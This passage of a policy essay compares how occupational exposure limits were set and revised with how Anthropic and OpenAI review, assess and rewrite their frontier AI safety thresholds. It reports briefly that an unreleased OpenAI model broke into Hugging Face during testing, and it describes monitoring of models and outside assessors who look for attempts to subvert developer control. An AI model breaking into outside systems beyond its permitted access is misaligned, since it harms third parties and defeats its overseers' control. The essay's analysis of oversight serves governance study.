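SCOEL also published its reasons, which let outsiders find the weak steps in a calculation. *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide*, a critical commentary, traces how SCOEL arrived at 5 ppm. Hydrogen sulphide did not damage rats' noses at 10 ppm but did at 30 ppm, the next concentration tested. SCOEL decided it needed no factor for differences between rats and people, and divided 10 ppm by 2 to allow for limited data and differences between experiments and workplaces.

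The default factors under REACH for a 90-day study multiply to 25, which would give 0.4 ppm from the same starting point. SCOEL may have had good reasons to depart from the defaults, but a critic can see where it did and challenge that step.

In 2019 the European Commission moved its work on occupational exposure limits to the Committee for Risk Assessment at the European Chemicals Agency. EU countries nominate the committee's members, and the agency publishes their declarations of interest. Industry groups and unions can attend as observers and comment on draft reports, but they cannot vote.

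Some of the new committee's recommendations are far lower than SCOEL's. For lead, SCOEL recommended a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic metre in 2002 and the new committee recommended 4 in 2020, though toxicologists learned a great deal about lead in between. The EU set the binding limit at 30 in 2024.

The solvent NMP, which can harm unborn children, is a better test because both committees assessed it before the handover, using much the same studies. SCOEL recommended 40 milligrams per cubic metre. The Committee for Risk Assessment calculated 10, then revised this to 14.4 after the European Commission asked the two committees to resolve their disagreement. Both had conflict-of-interest rules, and the remaining gap came largely from their different choices of health effects and safety margins. Giving the work to a different committee can therefore change a limit for reasons unrelated to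 industry influence.

### Who reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports

In AI, the developer still decides whether to develop or release a model, and outsiders mostly comment on that decision. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision.

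Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold needs no outside review, although the Trust can ask for a review at any time.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so a reluctant executive can't block a review by declining to do so. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold, but it judged that its newest model did not. If that judgment determines whether a review is required, a redacted report on that model could go without outside review.

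Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor can the individual reviewers or their superiors, who also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. These are sensible rules, but they have gaps:

- Anthropic says reviewers should not depend "entirely" on work with AI developers, so an evaluator that earned 90% of its income from them might still qualify.
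- The policy sets no minimum period between working at Anthropic and reviewing it.
- Nothing in the selection rules stops a reviewer from taking a job there afterwards.

The rules on what reviewers can see and say are stronger. Reviewers receive the full report except for anything Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must keep trade secrets and similar details confidential, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the redactions were justified and whether the missing material affects any disagreement they have with the company.

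The review is weaker because comments can arrive more than a month after the chief executive has approved the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days after that. It says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board considers a report, but it doesn't yet require this.

At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't assess whether the company's conclusions were right, so a company that followed every procedure but badly misjudged a model would still pass.

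### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has gone further in letting outsiders work inside the company. Until recently, it even controlled what evaluators could publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account before publication.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced the first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

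#### Access

The assessors can see material that outsiders rarely could before, such as training data, monitoring records and versions of a model from different points in its training. METR can set its own priorities, within agreed limits, for investigating OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control.

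This is still far less access than an employee would have. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own assessment lasts six weeks and calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees.

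Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. But these terms would probably deter an employee who wanted to raise a concern privately.

The dispute has continued since the programme began. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research complains that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

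The assessors' four assignments are to study how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. None involves deciding whether a model has crossed one of OpenAI's capability thresholds, so the company still makes its High and Critical designations alone.

#### Conflicts and cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a required wait between working for a company and assessing it, in either order. The wait matters a great deal in AI because the same few hundred people could plausibly work for a developer or an evaluator, and assessors who hope to work for a developer soon have a reason to assess it leniently.

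Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but it could use that power to reject a known critic.

Goodfire's independence is less clear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

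#### Publication

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information. Apollo has similar terms, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce and Apollo can both explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions, which is a clear improvement on needing the communications team's approval.

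The most damaging restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives its full findings, but not the public.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so for a finding that OpenAI has put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, because readers need to know that while the decision can still be changed.

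GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Under OpenAI's programme, Transluce can escalate disputes to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. But a six-week visit is not continuous assessment, and OpenAI can end or change the programme at any time.

### Assessors who answer to the government

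A law could take these choices away from developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three proposals in Congress for an AI regulator in the Commerce Department would override stronger state laws. Amodei's November plan has much in common with the three proposals.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Set up the regulator and evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Revised, but not law |
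| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Amodei's plan | Require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training | Essay, not a bill |

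Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law that month, most of its measures would not take effect until the middle of 2028, because the draft allows 18 months to prepare.

The MONITOR Act would make the biggest change to who decides, since a developer would need someone else's agreement before release. But some of the greatest dangers arise earlier, when a company uses a powerful model internally. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could observe that use. If the law gave them a right of access, a company couldn't shorten their visit or choose which employees they met. Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give such evaluators time to work.

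A government regulator isn't automatically independent. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business, whereas OSHA is part of the Department of Labor. The Atomic Energy Commission set the beryllium limit for its own plants, and it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split those roles in 1974. A new AI regulator would be better protected from such conflicts if it had its own budget and if a separate technical body could publish findings the regulator disliked. NIOSH is that kind of body for OSHA, and it recommends a stricter benzene limit than OSHA's.

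### Evidence that would help an attacker

Publishing a study of benzene in rats doesn't help anyone misuse benzene. In AI, the most convincing evidence that a model has crossed a threshold may be a transcript in which it gives real help with a biological weapon, and a reader could use that transcript as instructions. Testers also have to protect their methods of getting past safeguards and keep their test questions out of training data.

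Developers can still publish the number of test runs, the success rate, the time spent on elicitation and the margin of error, since these details would give an attacker almost no help. Anthropic could safely have given confidence intervals for its weapons trials with experts. Companies should also distinguish evidence that is dangerous to publish from evidence that is commercially awkward. Anthropic allows redactions for reasons that include public safety and intellectual property, and promises to acknowledge and briefly justify each one. Most evidence about how fast a company's research is accelerating seems to belong in the commercial category.

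Delaying publication is enough in some cases. Once Google has fixed a flaw that Astra found in Chrome's JavaScript engine and users have updated their browsers, OpenAI can safely publish most of the details. But a method for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

A developer can give cleared reviewers full access to evidence that has to stay secret and let them publish only their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a version of this. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. Readers have to trust the reviewers' judgement and can't tell whether the developer showed the reviewers everything. If two teams reviewed the same evidence separately, they would expose some errors of judgement, but neither would notice a study the developer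 had withheld from both.

Disclosed redactions show readers where something is missing and roughly why, but not whether it would change the conclusion. Anthropic's request that reviewers address this question is therefore useful. Redactions also don't reveal evidence that never entered the report. For example, when the chromium industry kept its four-plant study from OSHA, no redaction indicated that anything was missing.

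A developer could deposit its raw test results with a regulator or court as soon as the tests ended, sealed until an incident occurred or a fixed number of years had passed. To prove that nobody had altered the files, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from their contents that would change if even one character did. The hash can't show that the files were complete or honest when sealed, and nobody checks the decision while the record stays closed. But employees who know that investigators may one day read their results have a reason to be careful. A sealed record would also survive, unlike the company letters that the ACGIH did not keep.

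These methods work best together, and they all need someone outside the company who is able to understand the evidence.

### Expertise and independence

Most people who understand an industrial hazard well have worked for the companies that create it or taken money from them. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have struggled with such conflicts of interest for decades. *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, a study of the Academies' panel on genetically engineered crops, notes that several members of a 1970 committee on the health effects of lead worked for companies that made lead additives. In 1997 Congress barred federal agencies from using the advice of an Academies committee if a member had a relevant conflict, unless the Academies disclosed the conflict and judged it unavoidable.

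The exception has mattered less than the definition of a conflict. *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies*, a 2006 report by the advocacy group CSPI, counted any relevant financial tie within the previous five years as a conflict. Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, reports that at least 56 of the 320 experts on 21 committees had such a tie. CSPI found no evidence that these ties had altered the committees' conclusions, though one co-author wondered whether they had made members less bold. That effect would be very hard to detect without knowing what a bolder committee would have written.

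The chemical industry has argued that excluding its scientists would deprive panels of the people who know its products best. *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists* distinguishes a conflict of interest, which requires a concrete financial interest, from bias, which anyone may have. Writing on behalf of CSPI in *Credibility of Scientists*, Goozner (2006) accepted the distinction but accused the industry's defenders of misrepresenting CSPI's objections to two scientists nominated to a government panel.

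The distinction between conflicts of interest and bias is useful, but it doesn't settle who should serve. A former AI researcher who has sold her shares no longer has a financial interest in her old company, but she may still share its assumptions about which dangers are realistic, or she may be its toughest critic. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers were among those who found the terms of the embedded assessments unacceptable. Conflict rules can deal with shares, salaries and job offers, but choosing panel members who disagree with one another is a better way to handle bias.

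CSPI's figures also suggest that committees would lose less expertise by requiring independence than industry implies. The committees had about 15 members each, and two or three of them had financial ties, so the Academies could fill most seats with people who had none. Finding independent experts would be harder in AI, because much of the knowledge about testing the newest models exists only inside the companies, and many of the people who have it own valuable shares.

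The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, can invite specialists who have both essential knowledge and a conflict of interest to its meetings on whether a substance causes cancer. They answer questions and explain their data, but they don't draft the assessment of the cancer evidence or take part in the final classification. Under the same rule, Dow's toxicologist could have told the ACGIH's committee what he knew about Dow's products without writing the limits for those products.

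An AI panel could treat a developer's staff in the same way. The staff would explain how they tested a model and what they thought it could do, and panel members with no stake in its release would decide whether it had crossed the threshold. Those members would need to be paid, since the ACGIH's unpaid committee members had too little time to check what companies drafted for them. A levy on developers could pay them, provided the regulator collected the money and chose the panel.

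## When and how limits are revised

Even a sound limit set by an independent panel can leave workers unprotected if nobody revises it when the evidence changes. Most of the exposure limits that US employers must obey come from the ACGIH's 1968 list. OSHA has tried to replace them all at once and one at a time, and neither approach has worked well.

### Why the 1968 list is still law

In January 1989 OSHA issued a single rule covering 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212 of them, set first-time limits for 164, and left 52 unchanged. It adopted essentially all of the ACGIH's 1987–88 list, which Roach and Rappaport called an "unprecedented action". OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent about 55,000 illnesses and almost 700 deaths a year and cost about $790 million annually.

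To get through so many substances, OSHA sorted them into 18 groups by their main health effect, discussed each substance briefly, and judged feasibility for broad sectors of industry. Industry groups sued because they thought some of the limits were too strict, as did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, because it thought others were too weak.

The federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the entire rule in July 1992, in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*. It accepted that OSHA could deal with many substances in one rule, but held that OSHA had to show separately for each substance that workers faced a significant risk at the old limit and that the affected industries could meet the new one. The judges also objected that OSHA had set many limits well below the levels at which studies showed harm, without explaining how it had chosen the safety factor.

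OSHA returned to the old limits in 1993. The carbon monoxide limit, for example, had fallen from 50 ppm to 35 ppm and went back to 50 ppm. A later plan to update the limits for about 20 substances produced no new limits.

The court had good reason not to accept the ACGIH's list on trust, because the sources the committee cited often contradicted it. But the ruling restored an older list from the same committee, which nobody had ever had to justify because Congress had let OSHA adopt it unchanged. OSHA can therefore leave a limit in place without evidence, even though it needs evidence on each substance to replace one.

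The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. Its 2012 report, *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting*, found that they took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The auditors attributed the delays to a growing number of procedural requirements, changing priorities, and the high standard of proof that courts apply to OSHA's rules. At about two standards a year, OSHA would need almost two centuries to redo the 376 limits it introduced or lowered in 1989.

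In July 2025 OSHA proposed changes to the respirator provisions in many of its rules on individual chemicals, but not to the exposure limits.

### What the benzene delay cost

OSHA first issued a 1 ppm limit for benzene in February 1978, lost a challenge to it in the Supreme Court, and reissued it in 1987. In *Quantitative Assessment of Lives Lost Due to Delay in the Regulation of Occupational Exposure to Benzene* (1989), William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan calculated that exposures above 1 ppm during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

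The range is wide because the inputs are uncertain. The estimate depends on how many people breathed more than 1 ppm and how much more they breathed. The risk per unit of exposure has to come from studies of workers with far higher exposures. The calculation also assumes that all employers would have complied with the 1978 rule, although some would surely have broken it.

The German risk figures for benzene offer a rough check on the range of 30 to 490 deaths. By those figures, about 19,000 workers breathing 1 ppm more than the limit for nine and a half years would result in 30 deaths. Reaching 490 deaths would take about 310,000 such workers, more than the 272,300 people potentially exposed to benzene in the early 1980s. The top of the range therefore requires either a greater risk per unit of exposure than the German committee assumes or much higher exposures, while the bottom requires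 neither.

### How two delays ended

OSHA's limit for hexavalent chromium dated from 1943. In 1993 Public Citizen and a chemical workers' union asked OSHA for an emergency limit. OSHA declined but agreed to start work on a new standard, then repeatedly missed its own target dates. A federal appeals court refused to intervene in 1998, when OSHA was promising a proposal for the following year. In December 2002 there was still no proposal, and the same court ruled that the delay had become unreasonable. It required a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by early 2006, and OSHA met both deadlines.

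A deadline can make an agency decide, but it doesn't improve the evidence. It may even help a party that wants to withhold evidence, as the chromium industry did with its four-plant study, because the party knows how long it has to wait.

The beryllium limit took longer to revise. OSHA adopted the limit of 2 micrograms in 1971 and proposed halving it in 1975. The Energy and Defense Departments objected that the change could endanger supplies for nuclear weapons, and OSHA never finished the rule. In 2012 Materion, the main American producer, and the United Steelworkers union jointly proposed a limit of 0.2 micrograms. OSHA adopted that figure in January 2017, 68 years after the Atomic Energy Commission chose 2 micrograms. OSHA estimated that the new rule would eventually prevent about 90 deaths a year.

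The agreement made the change much easier because the manufacturer with the most to lose had already accepted the new limit. But it also gave that manufacturer a say in when the limit changed, and workers can't count on a manufacturer reaching such an agreement with their union.

In 2016 Congress opened another route with a law that gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deadlines for assessing and controlling existing chemicals, including at work. In 2024 the EPA used the law to set a workplace limit of 2 ppm for the solvent methylene chloride, for which OSHA's limit is 25 ppm. Setting the limit took more than seven years from when the EPA selected the chemical, about as long as OSHA takes on average to set a standard.

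### Nine versions of one policy

AI developers can rewrite their thresholds whenever they like. All twelve of the frameworks that METR compared provide for updates. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, or about one every four months. Five of them appeared within five months in 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to comment first. The ACGIH usually gives outsiders a year to comment before it adopts a change.

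The table sorts the main changes by whether they made the policy stricter. Some could reasonably go in a different column.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified or reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research, and outside advice on assessments | Demoted the autonomy threshold to a checkpoint, dropped the sixfold buffer, and removed two kinds of attack from those the baseline security had to resist | Separated capability thresholds from safeguards |
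| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and a promise to reconsider every threshold whenever safeguards were upgraded | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Split the research threshold into two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must resist | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems, Risk Reports and a public safety plan | Dropped the promise to pause, the lower research threshold, the nuclear and radiological categories, and all references to cyber operations; made stronger security a recommendation | Divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel |
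| 3.1, April 2026 | – | – | Reworded the research threshold, and noted that Anthropic might pause in cases the policy doesn't list |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | – | – |
| 3.3, May 2026 | – | Narrowed the threshold for novel weapons | Refined the rules for updates on single models |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose redactions | Guaranteed the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Reworded the research threshold, and let reviewers divide a report between them |

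When Anthropic tightened the policy, it mostly added thresholds and promised to report more. Most of the loosening was in what the company would have to do once a model crossed a threshold.

The autonomy threshold was an early exception. In the first policy, a model that could survive and spread on its own would have needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. From October 2024, reaching that level would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that such a model would not need ASL-3 safeguards.

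Anthropic never set a threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy listed them only as a capability under "active assessment", and that Anthropic did not explain why it removed them. They suggest the company may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, the timing was unfortunate, because two months later its own Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step simulated attack.

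### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI has revised its *Preparedness Framework* less often. It published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In the second, it reduced four capability levels to two and stopped treating persuasion as a risk category. When announcing that version, OpenAI called the framework a "living document", a phrase Anthropic also uses.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again, eleven days after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It wanted a "broader approach" that combined its safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin reported that the company thought the existing document no longer fitted the systems it was building.

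The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap. The framework requires safeguards for High models before deployment, but only Critical models need them during development. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still being tested. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol.

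OpenAI has not published the new text, and the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* still appears to be the latest in early December. Two later OpenAI documents do not replace it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) set out guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run before it continues, and noted that the company was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) described the safeguards OpenAI uses during research, internal deployment and public release.

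OpenAI therefore assessed Astra under rules it had already decided to change and, to its credit, still placed the model at the Critical level. But those rules left a great deal open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objected that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. By the time OpenAI had to decide what safeguards the threshold required, a model had already approached it and a release was waiting.

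### Do thresholds give way when models reach them?

A sceptic would say that companies keep their thresholds only until a model gets close. The best evidence is version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards it had just relaxed. Previously, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to guard against were the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

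Anthropic explained the change by saying it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to result from someone finding a general way around the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model, which few employees could do anyway. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it seven months earlier, when it last rewrote the security standard, and did so only just before it had to comply.

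Other changes fit the same pattern. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, along with the promise to explain in detail how it had made such a model safe. In May it narrowed the threshold for novel weapons, after acknowledging that many models already crossed it on a literal reading.

Anthropic's defenders would answer that the early thresholds were badly drawn, as one should expect from a first attempt. The history of the autonomy threshold supports this view, because Anthropic demoted it before announcing that any model had reached it. The thresholds Anthropic added also support it, since a company that only wanted fewer duties would not have introduced one for sabotage. Williams and Freund welcome the frequent revisions and warn the industry against settling too early on one approach.

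Both explanations are partly right. The companies have been willing to announce meeting a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did in November 2026, when it told investors it had met its threshold for automated research. They have been less willing to keep the most demanding commitments tied to those thresholds. Before its announcement, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause and turned the strongest security measures into recommendations.

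These two facts may be connected. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. If that is right, weaker duties make honest announcements more likely. They also make them less useful, because a threshold protects people only if the developer does something difficult when a model crosses it.

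### Why exposure limits mostly fell

When committees have revised exposure limits, they have usually tightened them. Roach and Rappaport noted that the ACGIH changed some values every year and lowered most of those, sometimes to a half or a tenth of their previous level. Between 1945 and 1988, the recommended limit for benzene fell from 100 ppm to 10, and the one for vinyl chloride from 500 ppm to 5. Roach and Rappaport asked how the earlier values could have protected nearly all workers if the committee later had to cut them so far.

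The reductions show how the committee learned that a limit was wrong. When a limit was too high, workers fell ill and doctors eventually noticed. When it was lower than necessary, the main sign was an employer complaining about the cost, and the committee had other evidence to weigh against the complaint. The reductions don't show that the committee resisted industry, since it often made them decades late.

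An AI developer gets these signals in the opposite order. It notices a threshold that is too strict right away, because the threshold delays a product or takes up staff time. One that is too lenient may show no sign of trouble for years and then contribute to a catastrophe. Even a company with good intentions will therefore find more reasons to loosen its thresholds than to tighten them, so it needs revision rules that correct for this.

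It is also harder to tell whether a revised AI threshold is stricter or looser than the old one. With exposure limits, anyone can see that 5 ppm is stricter than 500 ppm. When Anthropic reworded its research threshold in April 2026, it described the new version's changes as "mostly clarificatory". A reader would have to compare the two texts closely to judge whether that was right.

### Scheduled reviews

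A fixed timetable is the simplest protection against limits that nobody revisits. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main outdoor air standards every five years. The agency often misses the deadline, but campaigners can then sue immediately. OSHA had no such deadline for chromium, and Public Citizen waited more than nine years before a court agreed that the agency's delay was unreasonable.

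A review timetable achieves little if the reviewers can reissue the old limit, as the ACGIH did with asbestos for more than two decades. A useful review would require a written decision on each threshold that sets out the new evidence and explains why the threshold should stay or change.

California already requires something close to this for AI. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. However, a company can comply through a document separate from its better-known safety policy. Anthropic has a compliance framework in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has one in addition to its *Preparedness Framework*. If the law's revision rules apply only to the compliance documents, a company could still change the better-known policy without following those rules.

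AI capabilities can also change substantially within a year. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to a possibly Critical one in about six months, so a developer that relied on annual reviews could go through the same change between two of them.

### Named triggers

A rule can also require a review after a particular event, such as the publication of a study that finds harm from a chemical at or below its current limit. Such a rule would have required the ACGIH to reconsider its vinyl chloride limit in 1961, when Dow's scientists published their animal experiments. Instead, the ACGIH left the limit unchanged for ten more years.

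Anthropic adopted a trigger of its own in version 2.1 of its policy, promising to reconsider all its capability thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards. It moved to ASL-3 two months later and released the next version of the policy nine months after that. The current text no longer includes the promise. If the promise had included a deadline, readers could have judged whether Anthropic kept it.

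The best triggers for a review are events that outsiders can observe, such as a serious incident, a model's designation at a new level, or a government evaluator's finding. If a trigger depends on the company's private view of a model, the company can delay the review by delaying its conclusion.

### A higher bar for loosening

OSHA faces the same burden of proof whether it wants to raise a limit or lower it. Since most of its limits are too high, this mainly keeps the old limits in place. An AI rule could instead make thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen. A developer could tighten a threshold immediately, but to loosen one, it would have to publish the plan several months ahead, respond to comments and get approval from a body with no stake in the product.

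Such a rule could have prevented the ACGIH's hasty decision in 1968 to raise the limit for tetraethyl lead. If the committee had needed published evidence and had to give several months' notice, other scientists, including the lead industry's own expert, Robert Kehoe, would have had time to object. The rule would also have delayed Anthropic's version 2.2 until after the release of Opus 4. Anthropic would then have had to meet the original security standard, postpone the model or openly admit an exception.

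Someone has to decide which changes count as loosening. One test is to apply the old and new texts to every model the company has or expects to have within a year. If the new text would give the company fewer duties for any of those models, the change is a loosening, whatever the company calls it. By this test, the May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold was clearly a loosening, even if it was also a sensible correction.

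That example shows a drawback of the rule, because a developer shouldn't have to keep a badly worded threshold for long. Making thresholds hard to loosen could also lead companies to write vague or weak ones from the start. An outside body could quickly approve the correction of an obvious drafting error, but a company that writes its own thresholds can still start with weak ones. The rule would therefore work much better if someone else set the minimum.

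### Interim limits

A regulator that needs years to finish a standard can protect people in the meantime with a temporary one. OSHA can issue an emergency limit when workers face grave danger, and is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. It did this for vinyl chloride in 1974, setting a much stricter permanent limit about six months after the emergency one. In 1983, OSHA issued an emergency limit for asbestos, which it estimated would save about 80 lives in six months. A court struck the limit down because it found the estimate too uncertain and thought OSHA could use its ordinary procedures.

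OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it imposed stricter security and monitoring on Astra before deciding whether the model was Critical and before beginning to publish new rules. This let it act within days. But OpenAI set out the measures in a series of announcements and left its formal framework unchanged, so outsiders can't easily tell which measures it must keep and which it could quietly drop.

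Temporary limits also tend to last, as the Atomic Energy Commission's tentative figure for beryllium did. An interim limit needs an expiry date and a rule about what happens then. Industry has a reason to delay the permanent standard if the interim limit lapses, but a reason to help finish it if the limit becomes stricter on expiry.

### Signposts

Adaptive planning, which Walker, Rahman and Cave describe in *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001), is a more general method for making decisions under deep uncertainty. Planners adopt a basic policy and write down the assumptions that must hold for it to succeed. For each important assumption they choose a signpost, something they can monitor to see whether the assumption still holds. They also set a trigger value for each signpost and decide in advance what to do if it is reached, such as adjusting the policy or reconsidering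 it entirely.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan uses this approach to protect London from flooding. The agency doesn't know how fast the sea will rise, so it monitors ten indicators, including sea level, and can bring forward or postpone major works such as replacing the Thames Barrier.

Signposts would have shown early that the beryllium limit was too high. An obvious signpost was any case of chronic disease in someone who had breathed less than the limit, and the Commission already knew of thirteen such cases among neighbours of the Ohio plant. If the Commission had written down its assumption that beryllium was about as toxic as other metals, it would have been much harder to leave the workplace limit at 2 micrograms.

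It is less certain that the method would have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI based its monitoring on an assumption about which kinds of work were most dangerous, and it could have used a model's score on tests of hacking ability as a signpost. But OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, and a signpost is unreliable if the measurement behind it is inaccurate. Another difficulty is speed. Sea level rises slowly, whereas an AI model could pass both a trigger and a dangerous level between two rounds of testing. AI signposts therefore need margins and frequent tests, as the thresholds do.

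Unlike capability thresholds, the signposts used in adaptive planning can track assumptions about people as well as models. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause largely because it expected competitors to continue even if it paused. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its training and published the reasons. One short pause doesn't prove Anthropic's assumption wrong, but a policy with signposts would have named such an event in advance as a reason to reconsider the promise.
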